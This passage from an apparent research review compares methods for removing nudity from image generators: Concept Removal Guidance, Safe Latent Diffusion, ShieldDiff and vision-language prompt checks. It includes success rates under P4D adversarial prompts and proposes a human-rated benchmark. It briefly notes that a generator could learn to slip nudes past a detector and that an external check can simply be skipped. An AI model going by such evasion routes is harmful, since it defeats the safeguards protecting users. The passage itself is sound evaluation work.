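where $\epsilon_S$ is the estimate for the unwanted text. $P$ is high when the user's prompt pulls the picture to nearly the same place as the unwanted text does. Suppose that for one element the estimate is 0.10 without a prompt and 0.50 for the unwanted text. If the estimate for the user's prompt is 0.45, then $P = 0.35^2 - 0.05^2 = 0.12$, which suggests that the concept is present. If it is 0.12, $P$ is about −0.14. Reversing all the signs changes nothing, because the differences are squared, so the method avoids the flaw that makes Safe Latent Diffusion miss many elements.

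The program adds up such comparisons over the whole latent and the steps so far, then includes a forecast based on the finished picture that the model currently predicts. If the total $C$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, it corrects the estimate:

$$\epsilon^* = \epsilon_p - \lambda\,\frac{C - \tau}{k\,\lVert \Delta \rVert^2}\,\Delta, \qquad \Delta = \epsilon_S - \epsilon_\varnothing$$

Here $k$ sets the weight of the forecast. With $\lambda = 1$, this is the smallest change that brings the total down to the threshold. Choi and colleagues used $\lambda = 1.8$ for Stable Diffusion 1.4 because a larger change resisted attacks better.

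On a set of P4D's adversarial prompts, NudeNet classified 85.4% of the original model's images as unsafe. Safe Latent Diffusion at its strongest setting reduced this to 78.8%, an ordinary negative prompt to 33.8%, and Concept Removal Guidance to 2.6%. Concept Removal Guidance also changed ordinary pictures less than the negative prompt did. Its FID from the original model's images was 36, compared with 52 for the negative prompt. The method's threshold seems to explain much of this difference, because setting it to zero raised the FID to 52. On two later models, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, the method reduced the unsafe rate on the same prompts to 6%.

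The method measures the presence of a concept, and Choi and colleagues caution that this doesn't definitively indicate harm. They tested their score against NudeNet's. They also used it to choose the unwanted text, picking terms that scored highly on pictures from adversarial prompts, including "Erotic Art". A nude painting gives strong evidence of nudity, so the method would probably suppress it along with a pornographic photograph. A higher threshold might spare the painting if the model links it less strongly with the unwanted terms, but so might Safe Latent Diffusion's weak setting.

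Choi and colleagues asked 30 people to evaluate pictures, but only to name the artist whose style they saw. After Van Gogh's style was removed from the model, people still chose him for 26% of the pictures meant to imitate him, down from 84%. Guessing among the five artists offered would give about 20%. People recognised the other four as often as before. On the same task, GPT-4o chose Van Gogh for only 10%, though that figure seems to come from just 20 pictures. Asking people is evidently practical, and a similar study could ask them whether a nude is acceptable.

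### Looking at the finished picture

Another approach, iterative prompt refinement, was presented at the EMNLP conference in 2025. It uses a vision-language model to check both the prompt and the generated picture, then rewrite the prompt to make the next picture safer. This can catch a nude generated from an innocent request, which a language model given only the words could easily miss.

Of these approaches, checking with a vision-language model handles context most directly. An operator could instruct the model to accept nude statues and medical drawings but reject sexual poses, and change the rule without retraining the generator. The operator would then set the standard of harm, but only as far as the model follows it, and earlier sections showed that such models often disagree with people about difficult pictures. The generator must also be able to carry out the revised request. Anyone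 who runs an open model can leave out the check, because it happens outside the generator.

*ShieldDiff* (2024) trained the image generator with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from scores given to its attempts. Pictures scored better when a detector found less nudity in them. The training therefore adopts the detector's standard, which ignores a picture's medium and purpose. The generator could also learn to make nude pictures that the detector misses.

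### One attack, five different results

All four 2026 studies used P4D to test nudity removal and included Erased Stable Diffusion for comparison. The figures show how often nudity came back.

| Study | Judge | Unedited model | Erased Stable Diffusion | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Text Prompts* | NudeNet, long list of body parts | – | 85% | 40% |
| Cai and colleagues | Not specified for this test | 91% | 79% | 15% |
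| Choi and colleagues | NudeNet, score above 0.6 | 85% | 15% | 3% |
| Xiang and colleagues | NudeNet, score above 0.45 | 100% | 69% | 26% |
| Xiang and colleagues | Combined judge | 41% | 4% | 0% |

The result for Erased Stable Diffusion ranges from 4% to 85%. Part of the variation probably comes from the attack, since researchers can either run P4D afresh against each edited model or reuse a fixed list of prompts. But in the last two rows, which come from the same study, changing only the judge lowers the figure from 69% to 4%. The final column is therefore not evidence that Concept Removal Guidance works better than TICoE.

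The study's own method beats Erased Stable Diffusion in every row. This is good evidence of progress in removing nudity, but keeping an acceptable nude does not improve a method's score on the test.

### The missing test

The fair test proposed earlier for human feedback would suit these methods too. Its pictures would need to differ in context and as little as possible in anything else. Researchers could start with sets containing a painting, a digital illustration and a photograph, all showing the same pose from the same distance with the same body parts exposed. Each set would have a sexual version and a non-sexual one. Researchers could then add medical pictures and clothed sexual poses.

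People would first decide which of the original model's pictures are acceptable. Chen and colleagues' 2025 benchmark of NSFW concept erasure used three experts, which is better than using a detector, but three people can't show how opinions vary. Google's rating study is a better example to follow because it had varied raters and about 32 ratings per image. Even with 32 ratings, if half the raters accept a picture, the true share of people who would accept it could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. Pictures in that range should count as disputed, rather than being labelled safe or unsafe by a narrow majority.

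The edited model would then generate several pictures from each of the same prompts, and new raters would judge them without knowing which method made each one. The raters would also say whether each picture fits the request, because a landscape is acceptable but useless to someone who asked for a nude statue.

The result needs two numbers. Removal, $R$, is the share of the previously rejected requests that no longer produce unacceptable pictures. Retention, $K$, is the share of the previously accepted requests that still produce acceptable pictures of the right thing. One way to combine them is

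$$S = R + K - 1$$

A model scores 0 on the nude pictures if it still draws all of them ($R = 0$, $K = 1$) or none of them ($R = 1$, $K = 0$). A method that removes 99% of what people reject but keeps only 20% of what they accept would score 0.19, while one that removes 90% and keeps 60% would score 0.50. The first method would rank higher if a nudity detector were used instead, because it removes more nudity overall.

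Researchers should also calculate the scores separately for different groups of raters, since a method might suit parents well and painters badly.

The first round of such a test would take about 19,000 ratings (32 for each of 600 pictures), fewer than the roughly 32,000 in Google's study.
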